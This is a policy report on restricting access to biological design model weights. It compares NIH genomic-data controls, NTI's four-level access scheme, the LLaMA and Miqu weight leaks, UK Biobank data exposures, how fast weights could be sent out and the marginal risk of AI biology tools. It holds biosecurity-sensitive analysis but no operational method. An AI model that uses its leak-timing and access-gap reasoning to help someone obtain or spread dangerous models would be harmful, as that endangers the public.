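# Vetted Access to Biological Model Weights When One Leak Cannot Be Undone

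## How vetted access works for genomic data and for biological models

Vetted access, sometimes called "managed access", means giving a sensitive research resource only to people whose identity, affiliation or project someone has checked. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares human genetic data this way, and biosecurity researchers now propose similar controls for AI models that could help a malicious user design a dangerous pathogen.

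Suppose the developer of such a model approves a hundred laboratories, and each downloads a copy. Ninety-nine keep theirs safe, but someone at the last one posts the files publicly or leaves them on a server that a stranger can reach. Anyone who finds the files then has the same model as the hundred laboratories, without having applied for access. The person who caused the leak is an insider, which here means anyone who has legitimate access or uses a legitimate user's account, whether they are malicious or careless.

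Whether the developer should have approved a hundred laboratories, ten or none depends largely on two quantities. The leak rate, p, is the probability that one user causes a public leak in one year. The lead time, T, is how long the restricted model stays ahead of anything openly available. After that, a leak gives strangers little they could not already download. The proposals borrow much of their procedure from genomic data, so the answer also depends on whether such data are a good guide to what happens when a model leaks.

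### Weights, downloads and hosted access

The most important files in a trained AI model hold its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, separate the weights from the code and the training data because each gives its holder something different. The code contains the architecture and the algorithms, and a journal reviewer can often judge a developer's contribution from it alone. Someone with the code and the training data can build an equivalent model if they have the skill and can pay for the computing, which is why restricting the data is a separate idea. Someone with the code and the weights already has the complete working model.

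A biological design model is an AI model trained on biological data to predict the properties of proteins, genomes or other biological molecules, or to propose new ones. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, and ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, can generate new proteins. Both are harmless examples, and their developers already give different people different levels of access. Anyone can query a version of AlphaFold 3 hosted by Google DeepMind, while users who show an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale lets users query ESM3 and has openly released a smaller version for academic research.

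Under hosted access, the weights stay on the host's machines and the user sends queries through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The host can count the queries, screen them for biosecurity concerns, refuse to answer, and ask the user what they are doing. Some hosts also let users fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) without giving them the weights. Under download access, the user receives the weights and can query and fine-tune the model privately, and can also pass it on. Watermarks, screening systems and other built-in safeguards then give little protection, because the user can remove them.

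Carter and Butchello defend hosting on grounds of fairness as well as security. Many biologists lack the hardware and technical skill to run a downloaded model, so they argue that a well-run hosted service would serve more people than downloadable weights. This weakens the usual assumption that any move away from downloads harms science, though hosting does not help researchers who need to examine a model's internals.

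### How a researcher gets genomic data

Controlled-access genomic data are human genetic data that a repository releases only to approved researchers under a signed agreement. NIH's best-known repository is dbGaP, the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which links people's genetic data with information about their traits and diseases. The controls protect the people who gave the samples from being identified or having their data used for research they never agreed to.

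Since November 2025, NIH repositories have had to follow the standard application process described in NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025). The applicant must be a permanent employee at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher and must use an institutional email address. Postdocs and graduate students cannot apply, but applicants may name people they supervise, who then get access too. One approval can cover a whole group, so approving the hundred laboratories imagined above might easily give several hundred people access.

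An institutional signing official, who can legally bind the university or company, attests that the applicant works there and meets the criteria. The application includes a research use statement that describes the objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits any limits on data use. Collaborators at another institution normally file their own matching request. An NIH Data Access Committee then approves or rejects the application, and approval lasts at most twelve months. At each renewal, the repository authenticates the applicant and the signing official again, and the applicant must report any violations from the past year.

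Both the applicant and the institution sign the agreement. For data under NIH's Genomic Data Sharing Policy, the standard contract is NIH's Data Use Certification Agreement, with an addendum that lists the limits specific to each dataset. The signatories promise not to identify or contact participants, sell the data, or share them with anyone not named in the request. Since 25 January 2025 users have also had to attest that their institution's computers meet NIST SP 800-171, a US government standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information outside government systems. COGR, an association of American research institutions, judged this much stricter than NIH's earlier security guidance for genomic data.

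If data leak, the user must notify NIH within 24 hours of discovering the incident and send a detailed written report within three more business days. NIH can suspend access for the researcher or the whole institution and can ask a court for an injunction. When the project ends, the signatories must destroy every copy of the data, on their own hardware and on outside systems, except what the law requires them to keep. A researcher who moves to another university must close the project and reapply from there.

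Much of this depends on trusting users to attest that they meet the security standard, report their own breaches and confirm their own deletions. When NIH (2025) proposed new rules that December, it noted that the US Government Accountability Office had recommended proactive and comprehensive monitoring of researchers' compliance, which suggests that the auditors found the existing checks too passive.

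The purpose of the controls has grown beyond privacy. When NIH (2025) issued its security standards for repositories in September 2025, it also cited the need to protect Americans' health data from foreign adversaries. It had already barred institutions in designated "countries of concern" from access. In July 2026 the UK government published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), guidance for holders of genomic data that it funds. The guidance covers access decisions, cyber and personnel security requirements, and applications from abroad.

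### When NIH treats a model as data

A model that an approved researcher trains on controlled-access data is distinct from the original dataset but not entirely separate from it. NIH addressed this on 28 March 2025 in notice NOT-OD-25-081, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*. Generative AI models that approved users develop from controlled-access data, including their parameters, now count as "Data Derivatives" under the Data Use Certification Agreement. Users may continue developing such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they may ask to renew the project to postpone deletion. Pasting controlled data into a public AI tool is also a breach.

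This is a precedent for vetted access to model weights, since a government agency treated weights as a controlled object, banned sharing them and required their deletion. It is a weaker precedent than it looks because the agency was concerned with what the weights might contain about particular people, not with what the model can do. Two months later, in a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH explained that generative models may memorise their training data and later reveal it, which would expose the research participants.

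The rule can therefore cover a harmless model that predicts disease risk, if it is generative and was trained on dbGaP data, and leave out a model trained only on viral genomes. NIH's latest proposals would sharpen this distinction by limiting the Genomic Data Sharing Policy to human data.

Protecting privacy and limiting the spread of design capability also need different measures. Keeping the weights on a host's machines is a strong protection against the spread of design capability, because users send queries without ever holding the model. It protects privacy less, because a model that has memorised a record may reveal it in an answer. NIH's list of relevant research includes a paper on extracting training data from language models already in commercial use.

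NIH described its rule as a temporary pause and promised guidance on how researchers might keep and share their models, but it does not seem to have issued any. The draft Controlled-Access Data Policy of December 2025 lists the kinds of human data that must have access controls and sets minimum conditions for repositories, including advance review of each request and authentication of the requester. It contains no new rule for generative models. The comment period ended on 18 March 2026, and NIH (2026) has since published the comments. In August 2026 the March 2025 notice was still in effect, with no sign of a replacement.

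That spring, NIH also revised its contract for people who build tools and platforms around the data, as distinct from those who do research with them, in its *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026). These developers still may not share data derivatives without NIH's approval, and they must still destroy them when they finish. The examples of derivatives in the update are imputed datasets and single-letter DNA variants. They do not include model parameters, which NIH counts as derivatives in its 2025 notice.

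Genomic policy already allows something close to hosted access for imputation, a statistical method for filling in the parts of a person's genome that a cheap test did not read. Imputation needs a reference panel compiled from many other people's genomes. NIH lets researchers use such panels in limited circumstances, for example through the TOPMed Imputation Server. Researchers upload their own data and receive encrypted results, and the server deletes the data after seven days. NIH does not let approved users set up their own panels or servers. In the December proposals, it asked whether to relax this ban if the server resists attacks on the underlying data, meets NIH's security standards, and is funded or operated by a federal agency. Researchers benefit from the panel, a sensitive derivative of genomic data, without receiving a copy of it, and a hosted biological model would work in much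 the same way.

### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's four levels

The most developed plan for biological models is Carter and Butchello's, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published in January 2026. They drew on six interviews with people who had run or considered managed access in the life sciences, fifteen further interviews and a workshop in September 2025. The plan therefore has a solid base in practitioners' experience, but the interviews cannot show how often approved users will break a licence.

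The plan sorts models into four risk levels, based on how far they have capabilities that a malicious user could misuse. Features that count towards a higher level include new experimental data in a model's training or validation, and the ability to produce working designs far from anything in nature or to generalise across many organisms. Carter and Butchello expect few models to reach the upper two levels. They concede that nobody has established best practice for assigning the levels, so two careful developers could place the same model differently.

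| Risk level | Example from Carter and Butchello | Who may receive the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | A model for one virus common in gene therapy, unlikely to generalise to others | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
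| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new experimental data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to access it |

Above the lowest level, researchers can query a hosted model if they meet the conditions for downloading a model one level down. Querying a level 4 model, for example, requires meeting the conditions for downloading a level 3 model. The reasoning is that a host who can watch how people use the model needs to know less about them beforehand.

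A user counts as identifiable and legitimate after passing an automated check of an email address or phone number and showing an affiliation with an institution or group that has a plausible interest in such tools. If users must have a reason for access, the developer checks their identity more strictly, perhaps through a video call or a government document, and looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications or conference papers. These users also complete a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists. If users must have a specific project, the developer also reviews that project through grant documents, evidence of the institution's support or oversight, or a reference from a colleague who knows the plans.

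At level 2, these checks could amount to a simple registration form, and NIH does not regard a repository that asks only for registration as controlled-access. Companies that make synthetic DNA often require more than the level 4 checks before they fill a sensitive order, sometimes including signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. There is a case for asking less of model users, because a model produces only information while a DNA company ships physical material. But a developer that misjudges a level 4 user has handed over everything the model can do, whereas a DNA company that misjudges a customer has filled one order. The checks also include no counterpart to NIST SP 800-171, so a laboratory could pass all of them and then keep the weights on a badly protected server.

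Stricter checks would also have drawbacks. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that tests of legitimacy favour researchers at rich, established institutions over those at new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. One wanted a human to make the decision, so that unusual applicants could explain themselves. The work of checking also falls on academic developers, many of whom have small budgets and high staff turnover. They would need lasting support to run the checks for levels 3 and 4, so Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for hosting and shared platforms. Without that money, a small laboratory may find it easier to send out copies than to run a service.

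The most consequential entry in the table is for the full model at level 4, the most dangerous class, where a user who passes the checks may still receive the code, data and weights. Carter and Butchello allow this because other scientists need to reproduce, review and improve on results, and they ask developers to accept such needs as legitimate grounds for access whenever possible. The main barrier between that user's copy and the public is a licence. At level 2 the licence should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and at levels 3 and 4 it should forbid sharing altogether. Carter and Butchello suggest that developers ask for a real signature at these levels, since people click through online terms without much thought.

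As a stronger measure, the paper says developers could let users work with the weights inside a hosted, protected infrastructure that prevents anyone from downloading or exporting them. Biomedical data holders call this kind of platform a secure research environment. Users would have more freedom than with an ordinary query service, because they could work with the weights themselves, but they would not hold a copy. The paper says developers should have a licence, but only that they "could" pursue a secure environment. That order of priority is hard to defend for a model that would do lasting damage if leaked, because a licence sets rules for honest users but does very little to prevent carelessness.

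### Downloads for credentialed researchers

The comparison with genomic data is explicit in *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The paper is dated July 2025 and appeared as a preprint in February 2026. It is about general-purpose AI with openly downloadable weights, and it covers biology only as one of several fields where misuse could be serious.

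Özcan and colleagues want developers to base how openly they release a model on how safe they can show it to be. Most models could stay open. For a model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, they propose verified-access programmes that grant downloads only to credentialed researchers, modelled on dbGaP and UK Biobank, the British repository of health and genetic data from volunteers. They say such repositories ensure that only trusted users get access and hold those users to security standards that protect against leaks or misuse. The UK Biobank incident of 2026 is directly relevant to that claim. For wider use, they recommend sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without access to the raw weights.

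The same paper supplies a good argument against relying on contracts. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but people allegedly used the models for Chinese military purposes anyway. Özcan and colleagues conclude that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. Contracts should deter the hundred approved laboratories more than they deterred Meta's anonymous downloaders, because a university whose official has signed an agreement has a reputation, grants and future access to lose. This is probably the best reason to expect a low leak rate among the laboratories. But the contract does not bind someone who downloads a leaked copy, because that person signed nothing, has no access for the developer to revoke, and need not delete anything when the project ends.

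## What can and cannot be undone after a leak

A fair comparison of leaked model weights and leaked genomic data has to consider separately whether the copies can be recovered and what harm they do. Leaked data may be just as hard to recover as leaked weights, and some leaked models do no harm. The usual argument for guarding weights more strictly than genomic data mixes these two questions, because it compares the permanence of a model leak with the limited set of people a data leak can harm.

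### Recall, use and repair

When people call a leak irreversible, they may mean that nobody can recall the copies, that nobody can stop others from using them, or that nobody can repair the harm.

Recalling a leak means getting every copy outside the approved group deleted or returned, and confirming that none remains, which is often the harder part. UK Biobank's *Report for the ICO*, written for the UK's privacy regulator, describes a file of data from UK Biobank feedback forms that search engines had indexed and strangers had opened. UK Biobank took the file down in June 2020, as soon as a bioinformatics provider pointed it out. But its web logs went back only 14 days, so it could not be sure how many times people had opened the file or who they were.

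Stopping use means making the copies useless even though they still exist. A bank cannot recall a stolen card number, but it can cancel the card so the number no longer works. Repairing the harm means restoring the victims to the position they were in before it, or at least compensating them, as the bank does when it refunds fraudulent payments.

A leak is irreversible if nobody can recall the copies or stop their use. Whether anyone can repair the harm depends instead on what people do with the copies.

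By this definition, some accidents are reversible. If a laboratory leaves weights on an open server for an hour and complete logs show no downloads, it can close the server and nothing has leaked. The accident becomes irreversible once the weights are downloaded by someone the laboratory cannot identify or cannot persuade to delete the file. Quick detection therefore helps a great deal only if it comes before that download.

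### What a host can no longer do

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of queries, detect unusual activity, revoke a user's access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. They argue that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The developer keeps them over the hosted version, but shutting that version down after a leak would cut off honest users and leave the leaked copy working.

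Toh and Jain write about models that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Vetted download access falls between hosting and publication, because the developer has no technical control over the copies but still has a contract with the people who hold them.

| Power | Hosted access | Download access | After a public leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Yes | Only what users report | No |
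| Limit or refuse queries | Yes | No | No |
| Correct a fault or add a safeguard | Yes, for everyone at once | Only for users who install the new version | Only for holders who choose to install it |
| Revoke one person's access | Yes | By demanding deletion and trusting the user's word | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | By demanding deletion from every user | No |
| Know who has the model | Yes | Yes, if users obey the licence | No |

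The developer loses most of these powers when it approves a download. If the weights later leak, it also loses the rest, which are the ability to list who holds them and the right to demand deletion. A developer that would want these powers in an emergency therefore has to consider them before approving the first laboratory.

A leak takes away a developer's ability to update every copy of a model, a loss that is easy to underrate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a host can correct a flaw for all its users, whereas a correction to downloadable weights reaches only the people who choose to adopt it. Someone who plans to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version. The paper also notes that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Some of its authors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company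 that publishes open models and so has no obvious interest in exaggerating the drawbacks.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, calls open releases irreversible for much the same reason. Once people have the weights, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute them where the developer cannot see or influence what they do. This claim concerns whether the weights can be recalled and their use controlled, and it leaves open how large the resulting harm would be and whether anyone could make up for it.

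The largest general-purpose models need a lot of computing power and expertise to run and adapt, which limits who can use their weights after a leak. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. But someone with leaked weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), the director of the Meselson Center at RAND, an American research organisation, cited an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, then one of the leading language models. Nevo put the usual cost of running a language model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text).

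People who have the leaked weights can also modify them. Toh and Jain describe how people adapt an open model, combine it with others, and upload the result for someone else to adapt again. The developer's safety tests covered the original model, and their results may not apply to the modified versions. Someone with suitable data and skill could also make a leaked biological design model more capable.

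### Two leaks of general models

Language models have provided two public tests of whether anyone can get leaked weights back. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 under a noncommercial research licence. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta approved applicants case by case from universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. This was vetted download access as this report's proposals use the term, though the vetting was light.

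The model stayed within that group for a week. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights, and a link to it appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. A torrent has no central server that an owner could have shut down. People who download the file can also share pieces of it, so it remains available as long as some of them stay connected. The same day, someone proposed adding the link to the documentation in Meta's code repository. A day later, someone else proposed links to copies on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

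Meta began sending takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing code, about a repository that helped people download LLaMA. Meta's agent had reviewed what it called a representative number of the copies other people had made of the repository, and by the next day GitHub had applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

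This was fast and thorough for a takedown. But the GitHub repository contained a script that fetched the weights from somewhere else, so removing it made the files less convenient to get without deleting them. The notices made LLaMA harder to find on two respectable websites, but could not remove it from the computers of people who were sharing the torrent or had already downloaded it without telling anyone.

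In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that bad actors would always be able to get models like its LLaMA once they were public. Their letter, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023), also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA. The researchers took Alpaca offline soon after release because it gave wrong and troubling answers. They could do so because Stanford was running the chatbot itself, but Meta could not withdraw the leaked LLaMA weights in the same way.

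It is not clear who leaked LLaMA. Vice reported only that a 4chan member had shared the file. Meta told Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, so the leaker may not have been an approved researcher. The senators asked how many people Meta had approved and how it had chosen them. Without the number of people approved, nobody can estimate the leak rate, p, from this incident.

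The second leak, in 2024, involved a model from the French company Mistral. Someone uploaded it anonymously to Hugging Face under the name Miqu, and The Decoder reported that a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, in a statement carried by VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The files were a watermarked version of an old model, quantised to save space by storing each weight with less precision.

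Despite its reduced precision, the leaked copy matched or beat Mistral's best openly available model on most measures in early tests by users. Mensch responded on Hugging Face by jokingly suggesting that the uploader might consider attribution. In the thread that followed, *Might consider attribution*, users asked for the full-precision weights and the name of the leaker, whom Mensch had identified only by employer and only in general terms. Mistral knew roughly where the leak came from, but tracing a leak cannot bring the files back, although it may deter future leaks.

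Neither company had tried very hard to keep its model secret. Nevo said that Meta was giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway. In July 2023, 137 days after the torrent appeared, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download under its licence. Miqu was built on Llama 2, according to The Decoder. The two leaks are therefore strong evidence about whether leaked weights can be recalled, but weak evidence about how much harm a leak can do or how often carefully chosen laboratories would leak a model that they knew to be dangerous.

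A government might pursue a leaked biological model far more forcefully than Meta pursued LLaMA. It could prosecute people who shared the files and compel websites to remove them, which would probably reduce the number of people who had a copy. But it could not confirm that no one still had one, and the remaining holders might include the people it was most worried about.

Nevo knew of only these two cases in August 2024, so his count does not cover the two years since. In that time, openly available models have clearly come closer to restricted ones. Zhang cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. This shortens the lead time, T, for general models. A specialised biological model might keep its lead for more or less time, depending on how many other groups have the data and the interest to build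 one like it.

### Is the harm from genomic data limited?

The best argument that it is starts from the fact that a dataset describes particular people. UK Biobank has about 500,000 participants. If one stranger obtains their records, all of them are at risk. If a million strangers obtain the records, each participant's risk may rise, but the file still describes the same people. A blackmailer or a prejudiced employer also has to identify a person in the file before the data are of much use.

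This puts a rough ceiling on the direct harm. If, for illustration, the worst likely loss were £10,000 per participant, the total could not exceed £5 billion. A limited harm can still be very large. But no similar calculation is possible for model weights, because the file does not identify the people who could be harmed. A dataset's custodian also knows whom to warn and can offer them help or compensation.

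Two facts weaken the argument. Victims of a leak cannot protect themselves by replacing their genomes, as they could with a card number. A participant's genome also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to take part, because a parent and child share half their DNA and full siblings share about half on average. If each of the 500,000 participants had ten close relatives, a leak could affect up to five million more people, or fewer if some families include several participants. The number of people affected is still limited, but it is larger than the participant list and can grow as more relatives are born.

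Copies of data are as hard to recall as copies of weights. UK Biobank has sent at least 80 takedown notices for participants' data on GitHub, but these notices cannot remove copies that people have already saved.

How much harm those files can do depends largely on re-identification, which means working out whose record is whose after a custodian has removed the names. On 14 March 2026 the Guardian reported that researchers had accidentally published UK Biobank data online dozens of times. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. With a volunteer's consent, a reporter found her hospital diagnoses in the data using only her month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*.

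UK Biobank's chief executive replied in *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins* that participants' information was safe. Collins said the files contained no names, addresses, exact dates of birth or health service numbers. He accepted that the possibility of identification "can never be completely removed", but said it would take specific matching information from another source. The volunteer had supplied that information herself, and she intended to stay in the study. He did not consider this a failure of UK Biobank's approach, and said that in 14 years the charity had found no evidence that anyone had identified a participant against their will.

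In their BMJ editorial *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley argue that records with ordinary demographic and health details are often unique, even when a dataset is incomplete. They also cite guidance from the UK's privacy regulator, which treats data as personal, even without names, if someone could re-identify the people in it using public resources and standard investigative techniques.

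Collins is right that one cooperative volunteer does not prove that a stranger could put names to 400,000 records. But the volunteer's consent did not make the search easier. Many people have colleagues, former partners or neighbours who know their birthday and roughly when they had a serious operation, and who could run the same search without asking. The lack of known cases is not very reassuring either, since someone who looked up a neighbour would have little reason to tell UK Biobank. A more realistic worry than mass identification is that someone who already knows the victim will use the file to learn the rest of their medical history.

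The Guardian's search relied on hospital records, so it is only indirect evidence about genomes. To match a genome to a name, a stranger would normally need something to compare it with, such as another DNA profile from the same person or a relative. Such a profile is harder to get than a birthday, but it may become easier to get as more people take commercial DNA tests. A stranger who fails to identify someone this year can try again later with the same leaked file and more outside information. Collins sensibly advised participants to be careful about what they reveal on social media, and in doing so conceded that outside information matters.

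The technology minister, Ian Murray, was less confident than Collins. After sellers offered UK Biobank data online in April 2026, he told members of parliament that he could not completely guarantee that nobody could be identified, according to AP's *Health data of 500,000 members of a UK project offered for sale* (2026). The data could include age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples.

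Some of the harm also falls on people who are neither in the dataset nor related to anyone in it. Rocher and Morley note that a 2024 undercover film showed a group that promotes racist pseudoscience claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data. If such a group used genetic data to support its propaganda, it would harm whole populations, most of whose members never gave a sample. Removing names from the file would not help, because the group would not need to re-identify anyone.

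A leak can also damage public trust. Rocher and Morley recall care.data, a plan for a central database of general practice records in England, which collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out of wider uses of their data. That dispute was about a proposed database, not a leak, but it makes it plausible that leaks could reduce participation in research and leave some groups of patients poorly represented in medical data. Unlike the exposure of a genome, this harm is at least partly repairable, because institutions can improve their security and regain trust.

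A weaker version of the claim that genomic harm is limited therefore holds. The direct harm falls on identifiable families, and extra copies cannot extend it indefinitely. The indirect harm affects more people, but mostly through prejudice or distrust that does not depend on who has the file.

### How quickly a copy can get away

A larger model takes longer to leak. Suppose a biological design model has 40 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and stores each in two bytes. The file is then 80 gigabytes (GB), or 640 gigabits, and a connection that carries one gigabit per second can send it in about 11 minutes. Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, could shorten this. At half a byte per parameter, the file would be 20 GB and take less than three minutes to send, though the model might lose some accuracy.

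NIH's 24-hour deadline for reporting a breach of genomic data is long enough for one connection at that speed to send the larger file 135 times. A prompt report could help the developer warn other laboratories, but it would probably come too late to contain the weights.

A large genome collection is usually much bigger. Each person has about six billion DNA letters, counting both sets of chromosomes. Two bits can record one letter, so a complete genome takes up about 1.5 GB and 500,000 genomes take up 750 TB. Sending that much data over the same connection would take 69 days. The raw output of sequencing machines is even larger.

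This advantage shrinks if someone stores only the differences between each genome and a standard reference. A typical person has perhaps five million such differences. At four bytes each, the collection would take up about 10 terabytes, which is still 125 times the size of the model but could be sent in 22 hours. The hospital records in the Guardian's investigation needed far less space than full genomes, which is why researchers could upload them with their code without noticing.

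If half of a genomic dataset leaks, about half of the participants are exposed, and each of them can be harmed by the leak of their own genome alone. Half of a model's weights, however, will usually not work as a model. Interrupting a transfer after five minutes might therefore keep a working model from leaking, but with a dataset it would only reduce the number of victims. Five minutes is also little time to notice an unusual transfer and decide to stop it.

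### Where the real difference lies

Leaks of genomic data and of model weights are both irreversible, because nobody can be sure of finding every copy and nobody can disable the copies that remain. The case for treating weights more strictly therefore has to rest on what a copy allows its holder to do.

A genomic dataset mainly gives its holder facts about existing people, and its most obvious misuse depends on those facts, though the holder could also use it for research or to train a model. A biological design model lets its holder generate or assess molecules that appear nowhere in the file. If the model is dangerous and nothing comparable is openly available, each new holder gains an ability they could use against anyone. It is uncertain how much ability a real model would add.

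Leaked weights are less of a problem than leaked genomic data in one respect, because they matter mainly during the lead time, while genomic data remain sensitive for as long as the participants and their descendants are alive. Nevo objected to a similar argument when his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether stolen weights lose their value as newer models appear. He said that if someone can use a model to do something terrible, it does not matter that its developer has a better one a few months later. He is right about better models that stay closed. But once an equally capable open model exists, the leak gives a malicious user little extra. The dangerous ability is then available to everyone, and the developer can no longer prevent this by guarding its own copy.

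The table compares a dataset of 500,000 genomes with a dangerous biological design model of 40 billion parameters that has leaked in full.

| | Leaked genomic data | Leaked model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the copies | Not possible with any certainty | Not possible with any certainty |
| Stopping their use | Laws may deter some holders | Laws may deter some holders; others lack the hardware or skill |
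| Repairing the harm | Partly possible, since the custodian knows whom to warn and compensate, but nobody can replace a genome | Depends on the misuse; nobody knows in advance whom to warn, and deaths are permanent |
| Who can be harmed | Participants and relatives directly, wider groups through prejudice or lost trust | Anyone |
| Effect of more copies | More risk to the same families | More people with the ability to cause new harm |
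| New ability for the holder | Limited, mostly knowledge about existing people | Yes, while nothing comparable is openly available |
| How long the leak matters | The lives of participants and their descendants | Mainly the lead time, T |
| Value of a partial copy | Enough to harm the people in it | Usually little |
| Time to send at one gigabit per second | 69 days for every letter, or about 22 hours for the differences alone | About 11 minutes |

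## How much a leaked biological model would add to what is already public

Leaked weights are dangerous only if they let someone do harm they couldn't have done before. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a new tool adds beyond that of the tools people already have.

The argument for closely guarding a biological design model therefore has three premises: the model can do something harmful that open tools cannot, someone who obtains a copy can turn its designs into physical agents, and nobody would otherwise have published an equivalent soon.

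There are three serious objections to the claim that a leaked biological model would add much to what is already public. Many of the tools that most worry biosecurity researchers are already open. Laboratory work is hard enough to stop most people, whatever software they have. And competitors may reproduce a restricted model within months. Any one of these objections, if correct, would mean that the leak adds little.

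### What anyone can already download

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. It is probably the most systematic attempt to rank such tools by how useful they would be to someone planning harm. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, viral vector design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It searched for tools in every category, selected 57 of the most advanced, and scored each for its misuse-relevant capabilities and for its maturity and availability. It then combined the scores to decide how urgently someone should act on each tool. The capability scores run from "very low" to "critical", depending partly on which properties of a pathogen a tool could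 help to change, according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*.

Zakaria puts the initial pool at 1,131 tools from 76 countries. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives 1,107. The discrepancy does not affect the results for the 57 finalists.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", for high concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of the Red tools were fully open source, which works out to eight of the 13. Of all 57 tools, 82.5%, or 47, had at least one open component.

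This is the best evidence that a leak would add little, but it is less direct than it looks, because availability is part of the score. A tool that anyone can download is more likely to be rated Red than an equally capable tool behind a login, so the scoring method itself raises the share of Red tools that are open. The index's team also found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and its accessibility. That finding avoids this problem and suggests that developers were not holding back their more dangerous tools.

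The percentages also come from a small group of tools that the team picked for being advanced, so they can't be generalized to the other thousand or so. Reclassifying one Red tool as open or closed would move the 61.5% figure by almost eight percentage points.

Outsiders cannot check the ratings because the team did not name the tools it assessed. In the hackathon paper *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution against guiding people to the worst tools. This is sensible, but a developer with a new model therefore cannot look up whether an open Red tool already does the same thing.

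RAND is developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which will assess new tools as they appear. The 2025 ratings still seem to be the latest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats them and adds that only 3% of 375 biological tools in another survey had any safeguards.

A leak of one of the five Red tools that were not fully open would matter much less if one of the eight open ones could do the same job. The index rates each tool on its own, so a high risk rating does not measure how much a leak would add. A tool that predicts the effects of mutations cannot replace one that designs proteins, even if both are high-risk. A developer could test how much the restricted model adds by giving two groups of trusted specialists the same harmless task, one with only public tools and the other with the restricted model as well.

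### Whether design models are good enough to matter

Some critics doubt that any biological design model, open or restricted, is yet capable enough to worry about. In the best-known statement of this view, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (December 2024) reviewed the evidence on chatbots and biological tools separately and concluded that neither posed an immediate risk. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere and Mistral, which publish open models, but others were at universities and research institutes.

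Peppin and colleagues questioned the threat from biological tools mostly because the tools were unreliable. Even AlphaFold, the field's great success, gave drug designers less useful protein structures than laboratory experiments did. Its predictions did not account for acidity, temperature or the other molecules that a protein might bind. They argued that tools that still failed in unexpected ways at their intended jobs were unlikely to be much good at proposing new pathogens or toxins. They also knew of no case in which anyone had misused a biological tool to cause real harm. They did not dismiss the risk from future models, and called for better experiments to measure it.

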